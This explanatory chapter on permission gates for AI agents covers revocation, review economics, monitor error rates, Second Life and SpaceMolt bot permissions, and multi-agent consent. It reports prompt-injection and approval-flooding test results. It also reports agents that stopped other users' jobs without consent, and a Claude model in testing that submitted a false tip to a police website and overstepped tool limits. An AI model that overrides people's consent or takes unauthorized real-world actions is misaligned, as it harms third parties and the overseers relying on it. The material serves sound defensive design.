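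Something a user trusted can also change while the permission she granted stays in place. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) calls this pattern "checked once, trusted forever". In one example, software checks an agent plug-in's signature at installation and relies on that result every time the plug-in runs.

A grant can also carry over from one person or session to another. If a couple share a hotel assistant and the software stores "may use the saved card" under the assistant's name, one partner's permission may let the other spend her money. The gate should store each grant with its user, agent and task, and check all three on every call. A sub-agent should receive only the part of the grant it needs, with the same expiry date.

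AWS recommends limiting each lasting grant to a particular command, pattern of arguments or resource, rather than covering every future action of one type. High-risk actions should need fresh confirmation at set intervals or not qualify for lasting grants.

An agent can also overspend a budget that covers several payments. When Kodathala and colleagues tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol, two payments that were each below the budget but together exceeded it both passed, unless the surrounding software kept a running total.

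To make revocation work, the gate should look up the grant in one central list each time the agent acts. If sessions keep their own copies, a grant the user withdrew in the morning may still allow a booking that afternoon. Revocation should also cancel approvals that the agent hasn't used yet, and the host should revoke any related OAuth token. Revocation doesn't undo earlier bookings, but if each receipt lists the grant that allowed the booking, the user can find those bookings and cancel them.

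### What deterministic enforcement guarantees

Ordinary code applies a limit consistently, while a model may not. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly denies access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

Engineers can also prove some properties of such a gate. Kodathala and colleagues used Tamarin, a program for checking security protocols, to prove that an ASU approval covers only one exact action and works only once. The proof rests on three assumptions, including that the page with the approval screen accurately shows what the user is approving, because the phone signs the digest without displaying what it stands for.

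The guarantee covers only requests that reach the gate, and it doesn't ensure that the rule is correct. In ceLLMate's tests, three models from 2025 chose policies and filled in values, such as a price cap, for 32 shopping tasks. They got everything right in 26, 27 and 31 of the tasks. The extension would enforce a wrong policy just as reliably, so the user has to catch any errors when she confirms the selection.

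A gate also can't correct a bad approval. ASU limits repeated requests, but when an agent flooded a simulated user with requests, attacks still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time. In those cases the gateway carried out exactly what the simulated user had approved.

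## Choosing which actions to review, and testing the choice

Each approval request takes the user's time and attention, so a builder has to choose which actions require one. The choice depends mainly on whether the user can undo the action, how much harm it could do, whether it affects other people, and how clearly the user asked for it.

### Sorting the actions

For the hotel assistant, the sorting might look like this:

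| Action | Can she undo it? | Cost if wrong | Others affected | Did she ask for it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for rooms | Nothing to undo | None | None | Yes | Allow |
| Book at $385 with free cancellation | Yes, until 5 March | Small | The hotel | Yes | Allow |
| Book at $430, non-refundable | No | $430 | The hotel | Only in part | Ask her |
| Tell the hotel she will arrive late | Not once staff have read it | Small | Hotel staff | No, but she may welcome it | Model review |
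| Cancel another trip | Perhaps not at the same price | The price of the trip | Fellow travellers | No | Refuse |

Yan sorts tools in a similar way, by what they do, how sensitive their data is and whether their effects reach other people, money or the physical world. Data sensitivity has its own label because reading a bank record changes nothing but still exposes financial information. Salerno and colleagues add that people want to be able to check afterwards what happened. A booking shows up in the user's account, but a phone call to the hotel may leave no record, so the call deserves more caution than its cost suggests.

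Intent is the hardest of these to judge from outside. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that manages an inbox and receives a request to forward the details of a family reunion. Perhaps only the user knows whether the sender is a relative. A better reviewing model wouldn't help if that fact isn't in anything it can read, so this is a good question for the user.

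Other questions are never worth asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) shows that a question has no positive information value if no answer would change the agent's beliefs, its authorization or the value of its later actions. For example, an agent learns nothing useful by asking "Shall I look for hotels?" when the user has just asked for a hotel.

### When a review pays for itself

For the remaining actions, a builder can compare what a review prevents with what it costs. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it is. Let d be the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, and f the chance that the reviewer wrongly refuses a good one. A good action is worth B, and the review itself costs c. If the gate lets the action run, its expected value is

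(1 − p)·B − p·L

With a review, it is

(1 − p)·(1 − f)·B − p·(1 − d)·L − c

Subtracting the first line from the second gives the gain from reviewing, which is positive when

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·B

The left side is the average loss that the review prevents. The right side is the cost of the review plus the average value of the good actions it stops.

This example uses illustrative values of p = 1%, L = $500, f = 3%, B = $2 and c = $0.33, which is about 33 seconds of somebody's time at $36 an hour. For d, it uses the 13.6% of planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped. A review then prevents 0.01 × 0.136 × $500 = $0.68 of loss on average and costs $0.33 + 0.99 × 0.03 × $2, or about $0.39, for a net saving of about 29 cents.

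If d falls to 5%, as it did among testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts, the review saves only $0.25, which is less than it costs. Review breaks even when d is about 7.8%. A builder who knows d can also solve for the lowest p at which review is worthwhile. With these figures, that is about 0.6% for a reviewer who catches 13.6% of harmful actions and about 1.6% for one who catches 5%.

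The formula treats each prompt separately, although one prompt can make the user less careful with the next. In Anthropic's test, d fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt if the fall was steady and the prompts caused it. With an expected loss of $5 per action, each prompt would reduce the value of every later one by 1.2 cents. A prompt with 30 more to follow would cost another 36 cents in lost attention, more than the review itself costs. This is a good reason to drop prompts whose benefit barely exceeds the cost of review.

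The Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, raised d compared with a conventional prompt, but it also raised c and f. Under the assumptions above about time and B, the Ledger is worth more than the conventional prompt when the expected loss p·L exceeds about 93 cents. The exact figure is doubtful, because people probably catch less when danger is rarer than it was in the study. But a builder can reasonably use a short prompt when the expected loss is small and a detailed one when it is large.

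The rule can also show when a second review isn't worth its cost. Suppose a model reviews every action first and catches 89% of the harmful ones. The harmful share would fall from 1% of all actions to about 0.11% of those the model lets through. Asking the user about each remaining action would cost 39 cents per prompt and prevent less than 8 cents of loss.

The cost c should include any delay as well as the user's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for missing information itself or ask a person, which involves a fee and a delay. If the fee is small, the agent does best to ask at once and keep searching until the answer arrives. The hotel assistant could likewise send the user the $430 offer and keep looking for a room under $400.

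### When refusing is better than reviewing

The rule compares reviewing an action only with letting it run. The gate can also refuse, which has a value of zero in this calculation. That turns out to be the best choice in the example above, because an action worth $2 doesn't justify an expected loss of $5. With d at 13.6% and the other inputs unchanged, the best choice depends on B:

| Value of a good action (B) | Let it run | Review it | Refuse it | Best choice |
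|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | −$3.02 | −$2.73 | $0 | Refuse |
| $8 | $2.92 | $3.03 | $0 | Review |
| $20 | $14.80 | $14.56 | $0 | Let it run |

B can be small even for an important action. If the user can easily do the job herself after a refusal, B is only the trouble the agent would have saved her.

Refusal is more clearly right when the possible loss is rare but very large. Suppose an agent proposes to delete an old database to save $20 in storage fees, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the database is still in use and would cost $1 million to lose. A review with d = 13.6% prevents $136 of expected loss for less than a dollar, so it easily passes the test. But the remaining expected loss is $864, far more than the $20 saved. The reviewer would have to catch about 98% of such mistakes for deletion with a review to be better than keeping the database.

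Averages also understate the problem for a company that couldn't survive losing $1 million, so it may sensibly refuse even when the expected value is slightly positive. The builder can often do better by changing the action, for example by having the agent make and check a backup first, which reduces L whoever makes the mistake.

*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a more general version of this result for an agent that must decide whether to act on something it remembers. The agent can act, abstain at a cost κ, or pay for a check that is right with probability r. If the memory is wrong and the agent acts, it loses θ. Let p⁺ be the chance that the memory is wrong after the check has confirmed it, and p⁻ the chance after the check has contradicted it. A check can be worth paying for only if

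κ/p⁻ < θ < κ/p⁺

Below this range, acting would still be better than abstaining even if a check returned a contradiction. Above it, the risk would still be too high even if the check returned a confirmation, so the agent should abstain without checking.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of memories are wrong, the check is right 90% of the time and abstaining costs $2. A confirmation lowers the chance of error to about 1.2%, and a contradiction raises it to 50%. The check can then be useful only if acting on a wrong memory would lose between $4 and about $164. A perfect check, if cheap enough, would be useful however large the loss, but neither users nor reviewing models are close to perfect.

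### Placing checks in a long task

The rule above applies to one action at a time. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) consider how often a user should check an agent's work during a task with many steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents, and seven were dissatisfied with checking only at the end. When people found a wrong result, they usually went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

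The model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected time for the whole process. Each step has its own chance of being right, and once one step goes wrong, everything after it counts as wrong. If ten steps are each right 90% of the time, the chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A later checkpoint means fewer confirmations but leaves more steps to search and redo after an error. The software works backwards from the end of the task, finding the best next checkpoint from each position. In a five-step example, the first two steps are the least reliable. Once the user has verified step 1, the model schedules checks after steps 2, 3 and 5.

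Zhou and colleagues tested the model with 48 people who supervised simulated agents that filled shopping baskets, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with one check at the end, checks during the task reduced the average completion time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred them. Nearly all of the benefit came from tasks with early errors. Completion time fell by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but rose by 4.5% when it came late.

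The experiment compared the model's schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that people do better with this schedule than with a simpler one, such as a check every four steps. Also, six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, which may have kept people alert.

The larger problem for a permission gate is that the model counts only time and assumes that a check always reveals an error. In the review rule, this means d is 100% and L is the time needed to find and redo the work. Zhou and colleagues' own first study casts doubt on the assumption about detection, because people missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials. In two of those, the agent had booked a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport, and it wasn't clear whether this was an error.

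The checks also come after the agent has acted. This works for a shopping basket, but a user who discovers the wrong dates after a non-refundable booking can't fix them by having the agent repeat the step. Zhou and colleagues leave financial losses and mandatory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. A builder can use the schedule to catch misunderstandings early, such as a search in the wrong city, and also require approval before every payment.

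Their model can also reduce checks as an agent builds a record of success. This is sensible for ordinary mistakes but riskier for prompt injection, because 50 honest hotel reviews are little evidence that the next one is free of planted instructions.

The practical effect of when an agent asks its questions is less settled. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) credits Lindley (1956) and Howard (1966) with the underlying idea that a question is worth asking if the information is worth more than the interruption. It notes that many later theories predict that timing matters but don't measure the effect for agents on long tasks.

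### What to measure

After choosing which actions to review, a builder should test whether the choice works. Four of the measures below come from Yan's study. The last measure covers actions that never reach the gate.

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | Overreach actions blocked ÷ all overreach actions attempted |
| Required actions completed | Required actions carried out ÷ all required actions |
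| Prompts | Approval requests per user over the same set of tasks |
| Total time | Time spent answering prompts and setting up rules |
| Share of actions the gate sees | Actions checked by the gate ÷ all actions the agent took |

Yan reports the first two together because either is easy to maximise alone. In Yan's simulated day, a gate that refused everything would block 100% of overreach but complete none of the required work, and a gate that allowed everything would do the reverse. Participants who approved each action themselves completed 94.1% of the required actions, and those helped by a model completed 96.9%, so neither group achieved its modest rate of blocking overreach by refusing everything.

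Combining the two measures into one accuracy score hides this trade-off, and the score depends on how common harm is. In the Ledger study, half of the requests were unsafe, and participants made the right decision 80.8% of the time with the Ledger and 68.3% with a conventional prompt. If only 1% had been unsafe and participants had behaved the same way, the Ledger would have scored about 86%, the conventional prompt about 91%, and approving every request 99%.

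A simple count of blocked actions also gives all overreach the same weight. In Yan's study, 98 of the 109 participants asked about an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight approved of it. Only 35 of 109 approved of a public post saying that the user was travelling, from which a burglar could learn that the house was empty. Yan therefore records what the task required separately from what the participant wanted. A tester should also report results for each type of action, or weight each action by the loss it could cause.

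To measure the share of actions that reach the gate, the tester needs a record kept outside the gate, such as the travel site's booking history. If 60% of harmful actions reach the gate and it catches 90% of those, it stops 54% of all harmful actions, which is the value to use for d in the review rule. A test that feeds actions straight to the gate would give 90%, because it leaves out the harmful actions that would never reach the gate in real use.

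### Testing designs with simulated users

Comparing many permission designs with real people is slow and expensive. Brigham and colleagues built Janus, a system that uses simulated users instead. Janus-Core is an agent in which researchers can swap one method of managing permissions for another, and Janus-Harness runs and evaluates the designs automatically. They used Janus to test six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three synthetic responders answering the permission requests.

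They found that the user's input was critical and could greatly improve privacy and security, and that help from a model could reduce the mental effort of deciding. Permission fatigue affected the results enough that they say designers have to allow for it. No assistant was best in every context, which fits the review rule, since p, L and d all vary by task.

One assistant turned a user's single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan, the simulations showed that a rule suited to one case might not fit a later one. For example, a user who lets the hotel assistant send her phone number to one hotel may not want it to send the number to every hotel that asks.

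The six assistants represent a range of possible designs. As Michael and Roesner point out, they aren't commercial agents or other researchers' prototypes, so the results don't rank existing products.

With simulated users, a builder can repeat the same test after each change to a gate and see what happens if the user starts approving everything. But someone has to decide in advance how attentive the simulated user is and how quickly she tires. A builder most needs to know these two things about real users, and can learn them only from a study with people. Janus is publicly available, so a builder could use it to discard weak designs and then test the best two or three with real users.

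### What zero successes in 720 attempts can show

A test with no successful attacks still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If attacks succeed at a true rate q, the chance of seeing none in n independent attempts is (1 − q)ⁿ. The largest q that remains plausible, at the usual 95% level, solves

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly q = 3/n. For the 720 failed attempts against each Claude model in the prompt injection test described earlier, this is about 0.4%.

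That calculation holds only if the attempts were independent, but they were ten runs of each of 72 scenarios. If a given attack either always works or never works, repeating it nine more times adds no information. The effective sample size is then 72, which gives the limit of about 4% mentioned earlier.

The truth probably lies between these figures. With m runs per scenario and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same scenario, a standard approximation for the effective number of attempts is

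n / (1 + (m − 1)·ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 720 runs are equivalent to about 131 independent runs, and the limit is about 2.3%. To lower the limit to 1% without guessing ρ, a tester needs about 300 different scenarios. Even then, the limit doesn't apply to an attacker who adapts to the gate.

The same care applies to studies of people. In the Ledger study, one careless participant contributes 12 related decisions. Hossain and colleagues' statistical model allows for differences between participants and between scenario templates. They also warn against treating the 240 test cases for their monitor as independent attacks, because they are scripted variants of a much smaller set of templates.

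A builder with a small test can start by counting the scenarios in which any run failed. If the gate stops the attack in every run of 18 of the 20 scenarios, the success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. Running each scenario 100 times wouldn't make that range much narrower.

### Why most alarms may be false

A gate can have a low false-alarm rate and still be wrong about most of the actions it flags. The share of alarms that are correct is

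p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where f is now the share of good actions that set off an alarm. For Hossain and colleagues' monitor, d was about 89% and f about 4%, so about 96% of its alarms were correct in a test where half of the actions were violations. With the same error rates and a different mix, the result changes sharply:

| Harmful actions | Correct alarms per 100,000 actions | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Share of alarms that are correct |
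|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 44,583 | 2,083 | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 892 | 4,125 | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 89 | 4,163 | 2% |

Even at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode, about five of every six alarms would be false if one action in 1,000 were harmful and the classifier caught 83% of those.

Such a gate can still be useful. If a false alarm takes the user a few seconds and a missed violation costs $10,000, it is worth reviewing 47 harmless actions to catch one harmful one. But after the first 40 false alarms, the user may have learned to ignore alarms and may approve the harmful action, which would make d lower than the calculation assumes. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and recommend studies that vary how often violations occur.

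A tester can measure d and f efficiently by planting many attacks, but has to estimate p from ordinary use. That estimate will usually be too low, because logs and complaints include only the harm that somebody noticed.

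## Permissions in shared and simulated worlds

A multiplayer world keeps running while a user decides whether to approve an action, unlike the travel site, where little changes while the user considers a $430 room. Many people and agents act in the world at once, and the operator's server determines what each of them can do. One agent's action can change land, objects or money that belong to somebody else. A gate therefore has to work faster and cover effects on more people.

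### A permission request in Second Life

Second Life is a virtual world run by Linden Lab. Its residents appear as avatars, hold land, and trade objects for a currency they can exchange for US dollars. Many objects contain small programs called scripts, which need a resident's permission before they can do certain things to the resident's avatar or account. The documentation calls every avatar an "agent", whether a person or a program controls it.

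Suppose a resident owns a ticket machine that she can wear. Its script has to attach the machine to her avatar and pay refunds from her account. Second Life's *llRequestPermissions* describes how the script asks:

1. The script combines the permissions it needs into one number, called a bit mask, in which each permission has its own binary digit. Taking money (debit) is 0x2, or 000010 in binary, and attaching is 0x20, or 100000. Together they make 100010, which is 0x22.
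2. The script sends the request to the resident's avatar and carries on running without waiting for the answer.
3. The resident sees a dialog listing what the script wants. The dialog never times out.
4. Her answer reaches the script as an event called `run_time_permissions`, which carries the mask. The script should check each digit in it before it acts.
5. If she agrees, a chat message tells her the object's name, owner and location, and which permissions she granted.

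In code, the request and the check look like this:

```
llRequestPermissions(llGetOwner(), PERMISSION_DEBIT | PERMISSION_ATTACH);

run_time_permissions(integer perm)
{
    if (perm & PERMISSION_DEBIT) { /* the script may now pay refunds */ }
}
```

The Second Life Wiki's *llRequestPermissions* lists who may grant each permission and when the server grants it without a dialog. These are some of the entries:

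| Permission | Value | Who may grant it | Automatic when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take money from the account | 0x2 | The object's owner | Never |
| Take over movement controls | 0x4 | Anyone | The avatar sits on the object or wears it |
| Animate the avatar | 0x10 | Anyone | The avatar sits on the object or wears it |
| Attach to the avatar | 0x20 | The owner or anyone | The avatar already wears the object |
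| Control the camera | 0x800 | Anyone | The avatar sits on the object or wears it |
| Put land up for sale | 0x80000 | The object's owner | Never |

The automatic grants make sense for a person who sees a chair and expects it to move her avatar into a sitting position. But an agent may sit on a chair only because a stranger suggested it in chat. A host that reviews permission dialogs but lets the agent sit on or wear anything will miss some grants, so its gate should check those two actions as well.

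The debit permission is much broader than the hotel permission. It is a single bit, which can't specify an amount, a payee or a number of uses, so the resident can't allow refunds of 10 without also allowing one of 10,000. For an agent's avatar, the simplest protection is to keep only a small balance in its account.

Permissions also don't accumulate. If the ticket machine's script already has permission to take money and then requests only permission to attach, it loses permission to take money. To keep both, the script has to request them together, again as 0x22, much as an OAuth client has to repeat its old scopes when it requests a new one.

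The dialog never expires, so the resident may answer long after the script has moved on to another stage of its work, and her answer then takes effect in the new stage. Second Life limits dialogs from one resident to another to five in ten seconds, which is still faster than anybody can read them.

### One answer for many scripts

A game inside Second Life may use hundreds of scripts, and a permission dialog from each would be too disruptive. The game's maker can group the scripts into an "experience". According to Second Life's *llRequestExperiencePermissions*, a resident's answer then covers every script in the experience, anywhere in the world. Later requests get the same answer without a dialog.

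An experience grant covers controls, animation, attachment, camera tracking, camera control and teleporting (mask 0x1C34). It doesn't cover money, so a script needs separate permission from the resident to charge her. This limit is sensible because a resident can usually recover more easily from an unwanted teleport than from an unwanted payment.

A resident who accepts an experience also accepts any scripts its maker adds later. A host whose agent joins an experience should record the grant and review it from time to time, since no dialog will appear later as a reminder. Unlike an ordinary request, the first request expires if the resident ignores it, after at least five minutes.

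### Rules for avatars that programs control

Linden Lab's *Scripted Agent Policy* applies to any program that automates access through the interfaces made for Second Life's own viewer. A language model that steers an avatar this way therefore counts as a scripted agent, or bot. Another Linden Lab policy covers any third-party client that logs in to its servers.

The owner of an account that runs mainly as a bot must declare it as a bot on a settings page. Bots may not inflate a parcel's visitor figures or get around residents' privacy settings. One user's bots share a limit of 5,000 messages a day, and a message to a group counts once for each person who receives it. An agent that sends six notices to a group of 1,000 people has made six calls but sent 6,000 messages, so a gate that counts calls would let it exceed the limit.

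Bots may not buy land on the Mainland, the part of Second Life that Linden Lab owns. modemworld.me's *Lab updates bot policy* (2014) dates this ban to January 2014, when some residents were using bots to quickly buy parcels priced below market value. The policy forbids automating or removing the human interaction that a purchase requires. A user who approves the purchase in her assistant's app and lets the assistant complete it would probably still break the rule, so she should buy the land herself.

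Since March 2023, the holder of an estate, a privately run area in Second Life, has been able to bar all bots except those on the estate's Allowed Access list, according to SL Newser (2023). modemworld.me's *Scripted Agent Access control for Second Life regions* (2023) describes the control as a response to concern about bots that collected residents' data and sent it elsewhere.

The control recognises only bots that their owners have declared. Scripts can check the same declaration through a flag, which according to the Second Life Wiki's *AGENT AUTOMATED* reflects what the user has registered. As on the web, agents that identify themselves honestly are the easiest to keep out. Linden Lab relies largely on residents to report undeclared bots, and it can suspend or close an offender's account.

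In *Revisions to the policy on scripted agents*, a resident called Bumping Pixels has proposed that every bot's profile link to the account of a responsible person, who would also have to state the bot's purpose when setting it up. Another resident replied that anything people could mistake for a human should be clearly identified. The proposal isn't policy, but it would let someone whose garden an agent had filled with furniture know whom to contact.

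### How Corrade answers permission requests

On the travel site, the agent asks for permission. In Second Life, it also receives permission requests from other people's objects, so its host needs rules for answering them. Corrade, a program for running Second Life bots, keeps these rules in an access control list. Wizardry and Steamworks' *Reply To a Script Permission Request* (2022) explains how to answer a request.

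When a script asks the bot for permission, Corrade sends a notification that identifies the script and the object. The software controlling the bot can reply with a list of permissions to grant, ignore the request, or purge all the requests Corrade is tracking. Before granting anything, Corrade checks its own list for the required entry, which is `economy` for taking money, `movement` for teleporting, `grooming` for attaching, and `interact` for changing the links between parts of an object.

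Suppose the ticket machine requests 0x22 from a bot whose list contains `grooming` but not `economy`. Corrade can grant part of a request, so the script gets only 0x20, even if the model behind the bot approves the whole request. The owner wrote the list in a configuration file before the bot logged in, and a persuasive message from another resident doesn't change it.

Only an object's owner can grant it the debit permission, so a stranger's object can't get that permission from the bot unless the stranger first gives the bot the object. A careful host will therefore review gifts and leave `economy` off unless the bot needs it for a job.

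### A game whose players are agents

Each world sets its own rules for bots, so a builder has to check them before an agent logs in. SpaceMolt is close to the opposite of Second Life, since its players are supposed to be agents. The programmer Ian Langworth recounts in *SpaceMolt* building the text-based space game with Claude Code over a weekend in February 2026. Users run the agents on their own software, and the agents trade, mine, fight and form factions in a galaxy of more than 500 star systems.

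The developers run the game server and keep its code closed. According to SpaceMolt, an agent can connect through MCP or a WebSocket, and both support the full set of commands. A user who restricts the MCP connection must therefore also prevent the agent from logging in through the WebSocket with the same password.

The server divides commands into queries, which change nothing and return at once, and actions, which run on the next turn. A turn lasts ten seconds, and each player gets one action per turn. Some queries let an agent check a price before acting, such as `estimate_purchase`, which returns the cost of an order without placing it. A trade requires one player to make an offer and the other to accept it. A faction's leaders can create roles with different permissions for its members.

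A gate that checks only command names can still let through an action the user has denied. If an agent calls `mine` while its ship is docked, the server undocks the ship first, which uses an extra turn. The ship could therefore leave the station even if the user had allowed `mine` and denied `undock` to keep it safely in port.

SpaceMolt's published instructions for agents leave people little to approve. They tell the agent to ask its user one question, "What playstyle interests you?", and then do everything else itself. The agent chooses a name, an empire and a strategy, and reports to the user as it plays. The website calls people "observers and coaches", and Langworth adds that they can interrupt their agents at any time and redirect them. SpaceMolt's *Game Clients* lists a strictly read-only viewer for those who only want to watch.

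This is a reasonable arrangement for a game whose credits have no value outside it. But the instructions also include installing software and editing settings on the user's computer, where mistakes can be serious. ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, points out that the installation relies on an outside package without specifying an exact version. The game's operator can suggest that agents act alone, but only the user can allow that on her computer. She can let the agent act freely in the game and still require approval for every change to her machine.

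### Ten-second turns and slower approvals

In the Ledger study, people took a median of 16 to 39 seconds per approval, depending on the display, which is 1.6 to 3.9 turns in SpaceMolt. These times don't include how long a user takes to notice the request. A delay of four turns means a little less ore if the agent is mining, but in a battle the other side keeps firing during the delay.

Escaping from the outer zone of a battle takes three turns, or 30 seconds. An agent that used the slowest display to ask for approval would typically still be waiting after 30 seconds. If the agent blocks the action and waits, which is the usual safe default, the user may lose her ship, its equipment and its cargo.

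In the game, a ship can wait in the "brace" stance, in which it can't fire but takes a quarter of the usual damage. Four turns of bracing therefore do about as much damage to the ship as one turn of ordinary fighting, and its shields recover faster. A builder can look for a similar holding action in other fast environments, and should let the agent use it without asking.

The user has to settle the urgent decisions before the agent starts. ClawHub likewise recommends clear limits on attacks, trades and item listings. In an invented format, hers might be:

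```
if attacked:           flee, and tell me afterwards
attack other players:  never
buy:                   at most 500 credits a trade, 2,000 a day
sell_ship, send_gift, faction_declare_war:
                       ask me, and wait as long as it takes
```

The last rule works because the agent doesn't have to declare war within ten seconds. Approval is still useful for decisions that can wait, and these tend to affect other players most. The builder should sort actions by how soon they must happen as well as by how much harm they could do.

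### Several people's consent for one action

Suppose an agent in Second Life wants to put a fountain on land that three residents share. Another resident, Mira, sells the fountain for 1,200 in the local currency, and the agent would pay with its user's money. Each party can agree only to its own part:

| Party | What it can agree to | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Linden Lab | A bot acting in the world | Declared, and at most 5,000 messages a day |
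| The three landholders | A structure on their land | One fountain, by the north wall, until 30 June |
| Mira | The use of her fountain | One copy, unaltered |
| The user | A payment from the account | At most 1,200, once |

The gate should let the agent build only what fits all four limits. The user's approval doesn't give the agent the right to use anybody's land, and the landholders can't authorize it to spend her money. The three landholders need to decide beforehand whether one of them can agree for all. Otherwise the agent might take the first "yes" as permission from all three.

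The gate can draw up one proposal that specifies the fountain, the place, the price and the end date, and ask each party to approve the parts that concern it. If Mira raises her price to 1,400, the user has to decide again but the landholders don't, whereas moving the fountain to the south wall would need a new decision from the landholders but not from the user. Just before acting, the gate checks that nobody has withdrawn their approval.

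The agent should pay as late as possible. If it pays Mira and a landholder then objects, the user owns a fountain with nowhere to put it, so Mira could agree in advance to a refund. The debit permission doesn't help, because only Mira, as the owner of the sales stand, can grant it. The agent has to make the payment itself, which is also safer because a gate can check a single payment of 1,200 more easily than open-ended access to the account.

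Collecting so many answers takes time. If each of the five people has an 80% chance of answering within an hour, independently of the others, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If the landholders have already agreed to a standing rule for small structures, only Mira and the user have to answer, and the chance rises to 64%. Standing rules are therefore most useful for parties who receive many similar requests.

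The parties should also agree on what happens if someone later changes her mind. Second Life lets landholders return objects on their land to their owners, so the landholder could send the fountain back. Someone would still have to bear the cost, and the user should know before she pays whether it will be her.

### When everyone has an agent

If Mira and the landholders have their own agents, those agents can answer within seconds but may not coordinate well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent (a coordinator) that serves every user with teams in which each user has a separate agent. It tested up to five models in 77 scenarios in which users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code.

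In every environment, teams whose agents could message one another did worse overall than the coordinator. With the computing budget, a coordinator running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, a team with messaging 30%, and a team without it 7%. In larger teams, many agents never acted. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

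Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A builder who measures only the group's result could therefore reward agents for overriding people, so builders should count violations of consent separately.

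The group orders and bookings are closest to the fountain. One user made a specific request, such as to order only a side dish or to eat early because of medication. The coordinator fulfilled the request about twice as often as a team with messages. The team's agents sent the request to the agent placing the order in 94% to 99% of completed runs, but that agent had it in context when it placed the order in only 47% to 67% of them, often because the message had not been delivered yet. When the request was in context, the order met it in 56% to 68% of runs, compared with 19% to 36% when it wasn't.

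Paliskara and colleagues then reran runs that had failed, with different rules:

| Share of failed runs that succeeded when rerun | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may check out | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| Server blocks checkout until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |

Giving one agent sole control of the checkout barely helped, since that agent could still order before reading the messages. The server's check worked much better and didn't depend on any agent's judgement. Written house rules against overriding others and checking out early also helped the Claude teams, but they kept overriding others. For the fountain, the gate should likewise block construction while a landholder's message is unread.

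Language models helped to write the scenarios, and a Claude model judged whether agents had consent, without a check against human judgements. In the clinic, better instructions closed the gap by raising the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%. The most useful instruction told agents not to offer urgent patients anything other than a same-day visit. Agents may therefore share a resource well if somebody has set the priorities, though in an open world there may be nobody with the authority to set them for everyone.

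### Rehearsal and rollback

Those reruns are a form of rehearsal, one of the main advantages of a simulation. The tester saves the state of the simulated world, including every balance, object and unread message, and lets the agents act. The tester then restores that state, changes one rule and runs the agents again. Because models don't always act the same way twice, the tester also has to rerun the agents under the old rule. In the table above, 73% of Opus 5's failures succeeded when rerun with the server's check, but 45.5% succeeded when rerun with no change (first row), so the check doesn't account for the full 73%.

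A gate can also test a single action in a copy of the world before asking the user, much as CAPER tries out a command in a sandbox before a model reviews it. The test might show that the fountain would block a neighbour's door. The result may be wrong if the copy is inaccurate, or out of date if other residents have since moved things. In SpaceMolt, the test would have to finish within a turn or two.

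Restoring a saved state, or rollback, is much harder to justify in a live world. If 200 players each act once every ten seconds, restoring the state from ten minutes ago to undo one agent's mistake could erase up to 12,000 actions, nearly all by people who did nothing wrong. It also would not make anybody forget a secret that the agent had revealed in chat. Repairing the particular damage is usually better, for example by returning the fountain and refunding the price.

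Rollback also can't undo changes outside the saved state. If a simulated hotel assistant sends a real e-mail, the tester can restore the simulation but can't recall the message. A test environment is safe for rehearsal only if the agent can't affect anything outside it.

### When a test reaches real websites

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its own tests had not always met that condition. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained restricted data, or exceeded the limits of its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal real-world impact.

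In the clearest example, testers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 on 18 July to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about a case. The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

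The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. According to a White House statement quoted in IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September. For about two months, neither the site's records nor Anthropic's monitoring had alerted anyone, so a test that raises no alarm may still have had effects outside the test.

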